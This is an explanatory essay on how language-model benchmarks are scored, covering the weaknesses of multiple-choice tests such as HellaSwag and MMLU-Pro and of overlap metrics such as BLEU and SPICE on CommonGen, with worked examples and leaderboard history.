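One objection is that open-endedness is a matter of degree. "What is 17 × 6?" has no options, but a program can check the answer. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of prompts, from factual questions with one correct answer to creative tasks with infinitely many. Its authors usually can't say how large the set of correct outputs is, but they can often say which of two sets is larger. "Name a land animal" has more right answers than "What is the fastest land animal?", and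 "Write an email" has more than "Write an email to Dan".

The number of acceptable answers is only part of the difficulty. Free text is easy to mark when there is a simple and reliable way to check whether an answer is acceptable, however many acceptable answers there are. A mathematical answer can have infinitely many correct forms, such as 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5, but Chandak and colleagues note that fixed rules are often enough to recognize them as equal. "Name a land animal" also has many correct answers, but a good list of animals would cover nearly all of them.

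A program can check whether a sentence meets one of CommonGen's requirements, which is to use the given words. It can look for forms of *dog*, *frisbee*, *catch* and *throw* with few mistakes. The required words also allow far fewer acceptable sentences than a prompt like "write a sentence about everyday life". But no comparable rule can establish that it makes sense for a girl to throw a frisbee to her dog and not to throw her dog to a frisbee.

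## What a correct choice shows and what it leaves untested

An answer key makes marking simple, but researchers still need a way to get a choice from the model. The two usual methods can give the same model different scores on the same questions.

### Two ways to obtain a choice

In the generation procedure, the model receives the question and all the options, labelled with letters or numbers, and writes the label of its answer. In the likelihood procedure, which Talmor and colleagues tried on CommonsenseQA, the model assigns a probability to each option separately, and the testers take the option with the highest probability as its answer.

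Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, applied both procedures to HellaSwag. Their likelihood score is an average over tokens:

L = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the first token, p₂ the probability of the second token given everything before it, and so on for n tokens. Averaging can change which option scores highest. Suppose one option has two tokens, each with probability 0.2, and another has four tokens, each with probability 0.4. The shorter option has the higher total probability (0.04 against about 0.026), but the longer one has the higher average.

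Which of two models does better on HellaSwag can depend on the scoring procedure. Qwen-2.5 32B scored 92 percent by generation and 84 percent by likelihood, while OLMo-2 32B scored 86 and 87 percent. Chizhov and colleagues suggest that Qwen gained on questions whose options are all poor, because a model that sees the whole list can pick the least bad one. Qwen scored 83 percent on those questions by generation and 70 percent by likelihood, but they make up only about 4 percent of the test, so they explain about half a point of its eight-point difference. Seeing the whole list may help on ordinary questions too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that models may choose the least incorrect option without recognizing any option as distinctly correct.

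The likelihood procedure suits small models that can't reliably follow instructions. Generation suits larger ones, but the wording of the instruction can greatly change the score. Chizhov and colleagues cite an experiment in which OLMo's HellaSwag score ranged from 1 to 99 percent depending on the prompt.

### Why the format has lasted

Two people scoring a multiple-choice test with the same answer key will give the same marks, and anyone with the questions, the key and the exact prompt can repeat the test.

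Researchers also know the chance level, so they can rescale an accuracy A on a test with k options to make 0 mean guesswork and 1 mean a perfect score:

(k × A − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

On a four-option test, for example, 62.5 percent accuracy becomes 0.5.

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error on its score is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 85 percent, that is 0.7 points on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions and 2.2 points on a test of 1,000 questions. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions the test contains, not for faults in those questions.

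Marking multiple-choice answers takes very little computation, although running the model can take more than it does with free answers. All the models that Chandak and colleagues evaluated wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions. They typically solved the problem first, then started again or went through the options one by one if their answer was not on the list.

Chandak and colleagues also write that Frederick Kelly, who introduced the multiple-choice format in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays, later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts.

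### Answering without seeing the question

To look for shortcuts in AI benchmarks, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question during training or testing. If the options contained no clues to the answer, the model would have scored at chance.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy from options alone | Rescaled (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
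|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA v2, on common misconceptions | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |

Chandak and colleagues trained on a benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise trained on a random half of the test questions and tested on the other half. HellaSwag has a training set, but TruthfulQA v2 has none and GoldenSwag is a single set of 1,525 questions, so under this rule the model would have trained on half of each of those two (about 760 questions for GoldenSwag). How the rule applies to MMLU is less clear, because the large training set distributed with it comes from other tests.

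Some of the clues are easy to spot. In an MMLU-Pro question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option lists six cell components and is much longer than the others. In another, about a change in entropy, nine options are numbers in J/K and the correct one is 0 with no unit.

Models score lower on the options alone without this special training. Qwen3-4B got 41 percent on MMLU-Pro with the training, but 23 percent when Chandak and colleagues just prompted it with the options. Still, *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that in 11 of 12 cases, models prompted with only the options did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

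Machine-written distractors make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten by adding wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the trained model's accuracy rose slightly even though chance fell from 25 to 10 percent. When people write the right answers and a machine writes many of the wrong ones, a classifier can learn to recognize the machine's style without knowing what is true. Chandak and colleagues found even higher accuracy, 61 percent, on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, which has a language model write the questions and all the options from a document. A difference between human and machine style can't explain that result. One possible cause is that the language model takes the right answers from the document but has to invent the wrong ones.

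### What is wrong with HellaSwag

HellaSwag has this mixture of authors by design. Its correct endings come from video captions and WikiHow articles, and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. A procedure called adversarial filtering kept the wrong endings that language models rated as plausible but people found nonsensical. The filter could remove only the clues that models from 2019 could detect.

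Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 validation questions. It found ungrammatical text in the opening passage of 39.7 percent of them and at least one other option as good as the official answer in 21.1 percent. In 84.5 percent, at least one wrong option was nonsense, which can let a model rule it out without reading the passage. Claude rated only 4.9 percent of the questions as high quality. These are one language model's judgments, and the total number of faulty questions depends on what counts as a fault. An earlier check of 300 questions, which Chizhov and colleagues cite, found errors in 36 percent.

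Chizhov and colleagues also removed the opening passage and compared each model's choices with and without it. On average, 68 percent stayed the same. They conclude that the passage plays no decisive role in those cases and that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure commonsense reasoning. The first conclusion is too strong, because a model that picks the right ending from the options alone will usually pick it again when given the passage, even if it uses the passage. For Qwen-2.5 32B, scored by likelihood, adding the passage raised accuracy from about 62 to 84 percent. The passage clearly helps, but 62 percent is still far above the chance level of 25 percent.

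Length is another clue. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72 percent when the correct ending was the longest option and 59 percent when it was not.

To make GoldenSwag, Chizhov and colleagues removed questions with these faults and any that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the passage. About 15 percent of the questions remained. Small models then scored below chance without the passage, but a classifier trained by Chandak and colleagues still reached 93 percent without it.

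The filtering may have helped the classifier. Chizhov and colleagues dropped every question in which the longest option was correct and the option lengths differed by more than a set amount, so the longest option is always wrong in the remaining questions with that much variation. When a small model scores below chance, the ending to which it assigns the highest probability is also usually wrong. A classifier trained on GoldenSwag can learn both patterns.

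### Order, labels and layout

Models often change their answer when the options are rearranged, even though the options themselves are the same. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that 20 models tended to favour particular labels, such as "A". It attributes this mainly to token bias, in which a model gives some letters a higher probability regardless of the options' content. In *Can Multiple-choice Questions Really Be Useful in Detecting the Abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues found sensitivity to order in both Chinese and English.

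Testers can cancel out the effect of option order by repeating each question with the options rotated through every position, but a four-option test then takes four times as many runs. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) controlled for order this way on questions about images and still found large effects from layout. The study combined four kinds of label, four kinds of punctuation after the label and three kinds of separator between options to make 48 formats with the same meaning. On one dataset, changing the format moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-lowest of seven to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. Newer models varied less. GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy, for example, ranged from 67.6 to 71.8 percent on another dataset.

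Part of the cause is how models divide text into tokens. Some models split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter they are supposed to output never appears in the prompt as a separate token.

*ABCD* describes an experiment on thirteen open models in which the questions and options were random words. The researchers picked one of the four options at random to count as correct. Several of the models scored above 95 percent by picking up patterns in the format of the test.

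### Do models use shortcuts when they can see the question?

A model does not necessarily rely on a clue in the options. In the entropy question, for example, the correct answer was the only option without a unit. Given the question and the options, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K. Its calculation left out the entropy lost by the surroundings, which equals the entropy gained by the gas, so it answered incorrectly despite the clue.

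Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the options alone. They used a contrast set, made up of pairs of questions with identical options but different answers. In one pair, the options are *the sun* and *rain*, and the questions are what some aerosols block to lower temperatures and which option increases moisture. A model that uses only the options will give the same answer to both questions and get exactly one right, so it can't score above 50 percent.

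They built 820 such questions from six commonsense benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, and ranked twelve models on both the original questions and the contrast set. Any model that owed its high rank to shortcuts should have dropped on the contrast set, but the two rankings were nearly identical. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so 0.88 means that about four pairs changed order.

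This is good evidence against the claim that models move up these rankings by ignoring the question. It doesn't cover HellaSwag, which was not one of the six benchmarks, or later reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) covers 27 models, including reasoning models, and 15 benchmarks. It compares the models' accuracy with the options in view to their accuracy on the same questions in free-text form, allowing for lucky guesses. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly in free text and guesses the rest from four options should score 70 percent on the multiple-choice version. If it scores 90, seeing the options added 20 points beyond what guessing would add.

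Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely, and guessing explained only part of the gain. Fixed rules graded the free answers, so some of the remaining gap could come from correct answers that the rules failed to recognize. In another comparison, models reasoned without the options and then had to pick one immediately. Raman and colleagues subtracted what each model could gain from the options alone, and all but one still got some benefit from reasoning with the options in view.

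These results are compatible with Balepur and Rudinger's, because a model can read the question and still use the options, for instance by trying each one in an equation. Such a model would do well on a contrast set, but its score would overstate how often it could produce the answer without them.

A model that chooses correctly without seeing the question may also be using knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, a school science test. The researchers also classified 180 written reasoning traces from three of the other models. Some used shallow clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model tried to guess the question and then chose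 correctly, its guess matched the real question 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it chose wrongly. The traces passed several consistency checks, though written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. A high score from the options alone therefore doesn't show whether the questions are badly written or the model is good at inferring them.

### Repairs and their costs

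Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, propose repairs borrowed mostly from educational testing. One is to have the same author write all the options in the same way. This removes differences in style, but it stops benchmark makers from taking correct answers from existing text and generating the rest with little effort. Contrast sets also help, but people usually have to write them by hand.

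Negative marking deters blind guessing. A four-option test might award one point for a right answer, deduct a third of a point for a wrong one, and give zero for a blank, so a random guess gains nothing on average. Negative marking is less effective against shortcuts, because a model whose clues give it a 50 percent chance of being right still gains an average of a third of a point per question.

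Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can find bad questions after the event. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a measures how well it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is negative, weaker models do better than stronger ones, which suggests an error in the key. The method requires results from many models, and it can only select from existing questions.

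Regularly replacing the questions prevents models from memorizing them, but somebody has to keep writing new ones. Raman and colleagues found that harder distractors, a popular remedy, were unreliable. Two Mistral models gained more from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Replacing the right answer with "No other option is correct" in some questions worked better. It cut reasoning models' advantage on the options alone from 12.6 to 5.3 points, although these models then chose the new option far too often. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models reasoned before seeing the options, but reasoning models may start reasoning again once the options appear.

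Testers can also require an explanation with each choice. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* reports that scores fell by 10 to 45 points across 21 models when the models also had to justify their answers. An explanation can also earn partial credit for a wrong answer. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, a model answers that heat, light and sound are forms of *fuel*, but its explanation correctly calls them forms of energy. However, someone has to grade the explanations.

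The most direct fix is to remove the options and have the model write a short answer. This eliminates every shortcut that relies on the options alone and is closer to how people use language models. Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most 7.2 percent of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations involve judging or comparing given answers, while multiple-choice questions make up 32 percent of the tasks in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. But many questions make no sense without their options, and somebody has to mark the free-text answers to the rest.

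## Scoring by overlap with human-written sentences

Overlap metrics let a program score a free sentence without judging whether it makes sense. For CommonGen, Lin and colleagues reported BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which come from machine translation and text summarization, and CIDEr and SPICE, which come from image captioning.

All of these except SPICE compare words or n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "A dog catches" contains three single words, two bigrams ("a dog" and "dog catches") and one trigram. Precision is the share of the system's n-grams that occur in a reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the system's sentence. An F-score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

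Suppose that the only reference for the frisbee item is "a boy throws a frisbee and a dog catches it", and that two systems return these sentences:

- "a dog throws a frisbee and a boy catches it", which swaps the roles and makes no sense;
- "the dog leapt to catch the frisbee its owner had thrown", a sensible paraphrase.

A good metric should prefer the paraphrase.

### BLEU

BLEU measures precision for n-grams of one to four words. The usual version, BLEU-4, is

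BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the precision for single words, p₂ for bigrams, and so on. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so a system can't gain by writing "dog dog dog dog". Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so b lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the references. It equals e^(1 − r/c) if the output length c is at most the reference length r, and 1 otherwise.

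The sentence with the swapped roles contains the same ten words as the reference, so p₁ is 10/10. Seven of its nine bigrams match, all but "dog throws" and "boy catches". Three of its eight trigrams match ("throws a frisbee", "a frisbee and" and "frisbee and a"), and so do two of its seven four-word sequences. The product of the four precisions is 1/12 and the two sentences are the same length, so BLEU-4 is about 0.54.

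The paraphrase shares only *dog* and *frisbee* with the reference, because BLEU treats *catch* and *catches* as different words. It has no matching bigram, so p₂, p₃ and p₄ are zero and so is the score. Including one of CommonGen's real references, "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee", raises the number of matching words from two to five and adds one matching bigram, "to catch". There is no matching trigram, so the score stays at zero. Some programs use smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers, but the result is still very low.

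The same thing happens with real captions. In *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022) scored the caption "A baseball player is swinging his bat to hit the ball" against five human captions of the same picture. The caption describes the picture well, and its precision for single words was 0.73, but its BLEU-4 was 0.000003.

BLEU gives a higher score to text that uses the same phrases as a human writer. On a benchmark, it adds up the matches over all the test sentences before calculating the precisions, so one sentence without matches doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) report in *Microsoft COCO Captions* that BLEU works well for comparing large collections but poorly on individual sentences.

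### ROUGE and METEOR

ROUGE rewards a system for reproducing more of the reference. ROUGE-2 is the recall for bigrams, which is 7/9 for the swapped sentence and zero for the paraphrase. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, allowing other words in between. The swapped sentence shares eight such words with the reference (*a*, *throws*, *a*, *frisbee*, *and*, *a*, *catches*, *it*). Precision and recall are both 8/10, so its ROUGE-L is 0.80. The paraphrase mentions the dog and the frisbee in the opposite order from the reference, so the longest shared series is a single word and ROUGE-L is about 0.10.

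METEOR rewards matching words even if their form differs. It pairs words that are identical, have the same stem or are listed as synonyms, so it recognizes *catch* and *catches* as a match. It then combines precision and recall and subtracts a penalty for scattered matches:

METEOR = F × (1 − γ × (chunks ÷ matches)^θ)

A chunk is a run of matched words in the same order in both sentences. The swapped sentence has ten matches in four chunks: "a dog", "throws a frisbee and", "a boy" and "catches it". F is 1, so the score depends only on the penalty. If γ is 0.5 and θ is 3, the sentence scores 0.97, but if γ is 0.6 and θ is 0.2, it scores 0.50. González-Chávez and colleagues point out that METEOR's settings are adjustable and that image captioning has no standard for them.

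### CIDEr

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely a caption matches the way most people describe an image. Their metric gives more weight to n-grams that are frequent in a sentence but rare in the rest of the dataset. The weight of an n-gram in a sentence is

g = (its share of the sentence's n-grams) × log(N ÷ N′)

where N is the number of items in the dataset and N′ is the number whose references contain the n-gram. Suppose that *a* occurs in the references for 1,490 of CommonGen's 1,497 test sets and *frisbee* in those for 15. With natural logarithms, the second factor is about 0.005 for *a* and 4.6 for *frisbee*, so *frisbee* counts for nearly a thousand times as much.

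Each sentence then becomes a list of weights, one for each possible n-gram. CIDEr compares the system's list with that of each reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the sentences share no weighted n-grams:

CIDErₙ = average over all references of cos(g of the output, g of the reference)

CIDEr = (CIDEr₁ + CIDEr₂ + CIDEr₃ + CIDEr₄) ÷ 4

If every n-gram had the same weight and the program didn't reduce words to their stems, the swapped sentence would score 0.61 and the paraphrase 0.03. Real weights would probably lower the first score, because "dog throws" and "boy throws" are rarer than "throws a". But CIDEr still rewards distinctive words that appear in the references. In CommonGen, many of these words come from the concept-set, so a system gets credit for using them even if the scene is impossible.

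Chen and colleagues describe a common variant, CIDEr-D, that limits the credit for repetition, penalizes differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. Scores can therefore exceed 1 and can't be read as percentages.

### SPICE

SPICE compares what sentences state, regardless of their wording. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". The captions describe very different pictures, but metrics based on n-grams rate them as similar because they share a five-word phrase.

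To calculate SPICE, a program first analyses the grammar of each sentence. Fixed rules then turn the result into a set of small facts, called tuples. A tuple can be an object (*girl*), an object with an attribute (*girl, young*) or a relation between two objects (*girl, on top of, court*). The program combines the tuples from all the references into one set, merging synonyms. If the output has C tuples, the combined references have S, and M of them match, then

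precision = M ÷ C, recall = M ÷ S

SPICE = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2M ÷ (C + S)

When worked out by hand, the reference about the boy and the dog gives five tuples: *boy*, *frisbee*, *dog*, (*boy, throw, frisbee*) and (*dog, catch, frisbee*). The swapped sentence also gives five. Its three objects match, but neither relation does, because SPICE gives no partial credit for a relation with one wrong element. The score is 2 × 3 ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.60.

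SPICE detects the error, but most of the tuples it checks contain only an object. CommonGen supplies two of the three objects, *dog* and *frisbee*, in the input, so the system gets credit for repeating them.

The paraphrase has six tuples: *dog*, *frisbee*, *owner*, (*dog, leap*), (*dog, catch, frisbee*) and (*owner, throw, frisbee*). Three of them match, for a score of 2 × 3 ÷ (6 + 5) = 0.55. An automatic parser might extract different tuples from either sentence, but with these tuples the sensible sentence still scores lower.

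| Metric, with one reference | Roles swapped | Sensible paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.54 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| CIDEr, all n-grams weighted equally | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| SPICE, worked out by hand | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Adding a second reference reverses the SPICE ranking. "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" adds two new tuples, (*dog, leap*) and (*frisbee, thrown*), bringing the combined set to seven. The swapped sentence still has three matches, so its score falls to 0.50, while the paraphrase gains a match for the leap and rises to 0.62. The choice of references can therefore determine which sentence scores higher.

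Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that SPICE ignores fluency and that a system could exploit this by listing the right objects and relations without proper grammar. They suggest adding a separate fluency measure where this is a risk.

### The first CommonGen scores and the human figure

Lin and colleagues used these metrics in 2020 to compare twelve systems. On SPICE, which runs from 0 to 100, the systems without pre-training scored between 12.85 and 20.05. Among the pre-trained models, GPT-2 scored 23.57, UniLM 27.43, BART 28.00 and T5-Large 28.86. Humans scored 52.43.

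Lin and colleagues called the human score an upper bound, but it comes from scoring the references against each other, so it measures how much the writers agree. For example, "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee" has five tuples, three of which match the reference about the boy and the dog. Its SPICE score against that reference is 0.60, the same as the score of the nonsensical sentence in which the dog throws.

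A system can also beat the human score without writing better than people, because it can learn which scenes and phrases the references are most likely to contain, while a person describes whichever scene comes to mind. González-Chávez and colleagues report that in a 2015 captioning competition, some models outscored the human captions on BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, but none did when people judged the captions.

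Scores also depend on the number of references. Chen and colleagues collected an extra human caption for each test image in the COCO dataset and scored it against the others. These captions had a BLEU-4 score of 0.217 with five references and 0.471 with 40. SPICE can fall as references are added, because the output may lack the facts they add. With 40 references, Anderson and colleagues found that human captions had a SPICE score of 0.074 out of 1, compared with 0.064 for the best model and 0.008 for random captions. Low scores can therefore still distinguish good captions from bad ones, but they are a poor measure of how good a caption is on an absolute scale.

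### How well the scores match human judgment

Lin and colleagues had five graduate students compare the outputs of six models, two at a time, on 100 concept-sets. This made 1,500 comparisons in all. The students focused on plausibility and agreed well, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.85.

The researchers used these comparisons to calculate how often each model ranked first, adjusted for coverage. They then compared the resulting ranking of the models with the ranking by each metric. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.94 for SPICE, 0.91 for CIDEr, 0.88 for METEOR and ROUGE-2, and 0.78 for BLEU-4. The CommonGen leaderboard therefore ranked systems by SPICE.

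The evidence for preferring SPICE is thin because only six systems were ranked. Without ties, Spearman's correlation for six items is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ 35

Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect order puts two ranks off by 1 each and lowers the correlation to 0.94. A second such swap elsewhere lowers it to 0.89, so SPICE's advantage over METEOR is about the size of one swap. Without ties, the sum of squared rank differences is always even, so the formula can give 0.94, 0.89, 0.83 or 0.77 but not 0.91 or 0.78. Those last two figures suggest ties or averaging. The 95 percent range is roughly 0.54 to 0.99 for SPICE and −0.09 to 0.97 for BLEU-4.

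The last of the six places was also easy to predict. ConstLeven, a model with no pre-training, ranked first in only 3.2 percent of cases, while the others did so in at least 21 percent. Every metric ranked ConstLeven last, so the metrics can be compared only by how they ordered the other five.

A different metric, METEOR, agreed best with a second set of human ratings. These come from *KG-BART* (2020), which introduced a version of BART that uses a graph of everyday facts. Three people rated five models' sentences for 100 concept-sets, judging whether the scene was reasonable, the sentence fluent, the wording free of repetition and the description natural. The average ratings, out of 5, were 4.27 for KG-BART, 4.02 for BART, 3.91 for T5-Large, 3.61 for UniLM and 2.98 for GPT-2. METEOR ranked the models in the same order. SPICE swapped BART and T5-Large, which gave it a rank correlation of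 0.90 with the human ratings, and BLEU-4 and CIDEr both had a correlation of 0.70.

The two studies agree that overlap metrics can separate weak systems from clearly better ones, at least among models of that period. They don't show which metric is best, or that a one-point difference is meaningful.

These correlations also concern whole systems, whose scores average out errors on individual sentences. Anderson and colleagues tested both levels with image captions. In a comparison of 15 systems and human captions, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgments, against 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. For individual captions from another dataset, the correlation was only 0.45 for SPICE, 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.14 for BLEU-4, compared with 0.73 between two human judges. (The first figures are Pearson correlations and the second are Kendall correlations, so the size of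 the drop is approximate.) A SPICE score is therefore a poor guide to whether a single sentence is good.

### How a fifth reference changed the scores

The fifth reference in version 1.1 lowered T5-Large's SPICE score but raised its BLEU-4, METEOR and CIDEr scores. The version 1.0 figures below come from *KG-BART* and the version 1.1 figures from Lin and colleagues.

| Metric | T5-Large, v1.0 | T5-Large, v1.1 | Human, v1.0 | Human, v1.1 |
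|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 28.60 | 31.96 | 44.90 | 46.49 |
| METEOR | 30.10 | 31.12 | 36.20 | 38.79 |
| CIDEr | 14.96 | 15.13 | 43.53 | 37.64 |
| SPICE | 31.60 | 28.86 | 63.50 | 52.43 |

BLEU rose while SPICE fell because their formulas treat extra references differently. An extra reference gives BLEU another chance to find a matching phrase. METEOR uses only the reference that fits best, so an extra one can't lower the score. For SPICE, a new reference also adds facts to the combined set, and each fact missing from the output lowers its recall. Even a word-for-word copy of the boy-and-dog reference would fall from 1 to 0.83 once the sentence about the leaping dog was added.

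The human score fell by 11 points and T5-Large's by less than 3, so the gap between them shrank from about 32 points to 24. No model had changed, but a reader comparing the two versions might conclude that models had closed a quarter of the gap with humans.

The formula doesn't fully explain why the human score fell four times as far. One possible reason is that the new writers' sentences also became part of the human average. If those sentences described different scenes from the earlier writers' sentences, they would have lowered the average both as references and as scored sentences. T5-Large's sentences stayed the same.

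Lin and colleagues settled on five references because the average similarity between references had levelled off, but adding the fifth still changed the scores. Vedantam and colleagues judged five descriptions per image too few to establish how most people would describe it, so they collected 50.

### The leaderboard from 2020 to 2022

USC INK Lab kept a public ranking of systems on version 1.1. Some of the main entries were these.

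| Date | System | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | T5-Large | 31.96 | 15.13 | 28.86 |
| August 2020 | KG-BART | 33.87 | 16.93 | 29.63 |
| January 2021 | RE-T5 | 40.86 | 17.66 | 31.08 |
| June 2021 | KFCNet | 43.62 | 18.85 | 33.91 |
| June 2022 | DKMR² | 44.33 | 19.54 | 34.59 |
| – | Human | 46.49 | 37.64 | 52.43 |

In two years, the best system closed about 85 percent of the gap to the human score on BLEU-4, but only about 24 percent on SPICE and 20 percent on CIDEr, so how close systems seemed to human performance depended on the metric.

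The last three systems in the table use retrieval. They search a large collection of text for sentences related to the concepts and give the best ones to the model along with the concept-set. The collections resemble the data from which CommonGen was made. *Retrieval Enhanced Model for Commonsense Generation* (2021), which introduced RE-T5, explains that its sources were chosen to be consistent with CommonGen's distribution. Two of these sources, VATEX and ActivityNet, are among the caption collections from which Lin and colleagues drew the concept-sets. The developers removed any sentences that appear in CommonGen, but other captions in the same style remained.

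He, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Metric-guided Distillation*, used BLEU to train as well as test DKMR², which finished first. They trained the part of the system that ranks the retrieved sentences to reproduce the order BLEU would give when comparing them with the references. On version 1.0, this training raised BLEU-4 from 60.27 to 64.19 and SPICE from 42.26 to 43.37.

Retrieval can also make sentences more sensible. Given the words *eye*, *hang*, *head*, *shut* and *squeeze*, BART produced "He squeezes her head shut, then grasps her eyes shut." DKMR² produced a sentence about a baby in a blue shirt who hangs his head and squeezes his eyes shut, with the baby and the blue shirt taken from a retrieved caption. This is far more plausible than BART's sentence, but a high score obtained this way partly reflects how closely the retrieval collection resembles the test.

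Cui, Bi and colleagues (2024) criticized this practice in *MORE*. They found that a simple keyword search of the original caption collections worked about as well as the specially trained retrieval systems, and warned that such a search risks leaking the answers. When they used text and images from the web instead, T5-Large's SPICE score on version 1.0 rose only from 31.62 to 32.34. They also adapted the model differently from the leaderboard systems, so the source of the text alone doesn't explain the difference in results.

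The fifth reference increased BLEU-4 by about two to three points for all the pre-trained models that Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned. But DKMR² fell from 64.19 on version 1.0 to 44.33 on version 1.1, and KFCNet fell from 51.46 to 43.62. An extra reference can't explain such drops. Differences in the scoring procedure may partly explain them. Developers could calculate version 1.0 scores themselves, but the version 1.1 references are not public, so He and colleagues had to submit their outputs for official scoring. For an older system, EKI-BART, He and colleagues list a version 1.0 BLEU-4 of 36.10, while Lin and colleagues list 32.5 on their version 1.0 leaderboard. Developers could also have adjusted their systems to the public version 1.0 references, intentionally or not.

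The official table has errors of its own. It lists BLEU-4 scores of 31.83 for BART and 30.62 for UniLM, but these are the METEOR scores from the CommonGen paper, which reports BLEU-4 scores of 29.01 and 30.73. All three scores for a system based on the smaller T5-Base are identical to T5-Large's, which looks like another copying mistake.

### Why GPT-4 scored below much smaller models

Cui and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning them on CommonGen. On a random sample of 500 test sets, GPT-4 scored 29.05 on SPICE. Cui and colleagues used the version 1.0 references, on which DKMR² scored 43.37 and T5-Large about 31.6. DKMR²'s score of 34.59 comes from a different version, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's.

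The fairest comparison is with the other models in the same study.

| Model | Test sets | BLEU-4 | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 1,497 | 21.44 | 26.69 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 1,497 | 28.91 | 28.89 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 500 | 28.35 | 29.13 |
| GPT-4 | 500 | 28.53 | 29.05 |
| T5-Base, trained on CommonGen | 1,497 | 28.93 | 30.95 |
| T5-Large, trained on CommonGen | 1,497 | 31.16 | 31.62 |

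GPT-3.5 scored nearly the same on the sample as on the full test, so the sample was probably not unusually hard. GPT-4 therefore did slightly worse than T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model from 2019, but it is very hard to believe that GPT-4 has less everyday knowledge.

Style explains at least part of the result. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's BLEU-4 by 7.5 points and its SPICE score by 2.2. The examples showed the model what sort of sentence the references contain, but three sentences can't have taught it much about the world.

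The references have a recognizable style. Lin and colleagues told their writers to use short sentences in the present tense, avoid pronouns such as "he" and "they", and use expressions like "a man", "a girl" or "a group of guys". A model trained on thousands of captions learns a similar style, but GPT-3.5's basic prompt specified only a short sentence consistent with common sense.

SPICE reduces words to their basic forms, so tense doesn't affect the score, but added detail does. If a system copies the boy-and-dog reference exactly and adds that the dog is in a sunny park, the sentence gains three tuples, for the park, its sunniness and the dog's location. None of them is in the reference, so the score drops from 1 to 0.77, although the sentence is still sensible.

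Cui and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write long sentences because they lack knowledge that people take for granted, and so need more words to connect the concepts. They also found mistakes, including sentences from both models in which music decorates a tree. These examples show that the models could fail at the task, but neither the examples nor the overlap scores can show whether GPT-4 failed more often than T5-Base.

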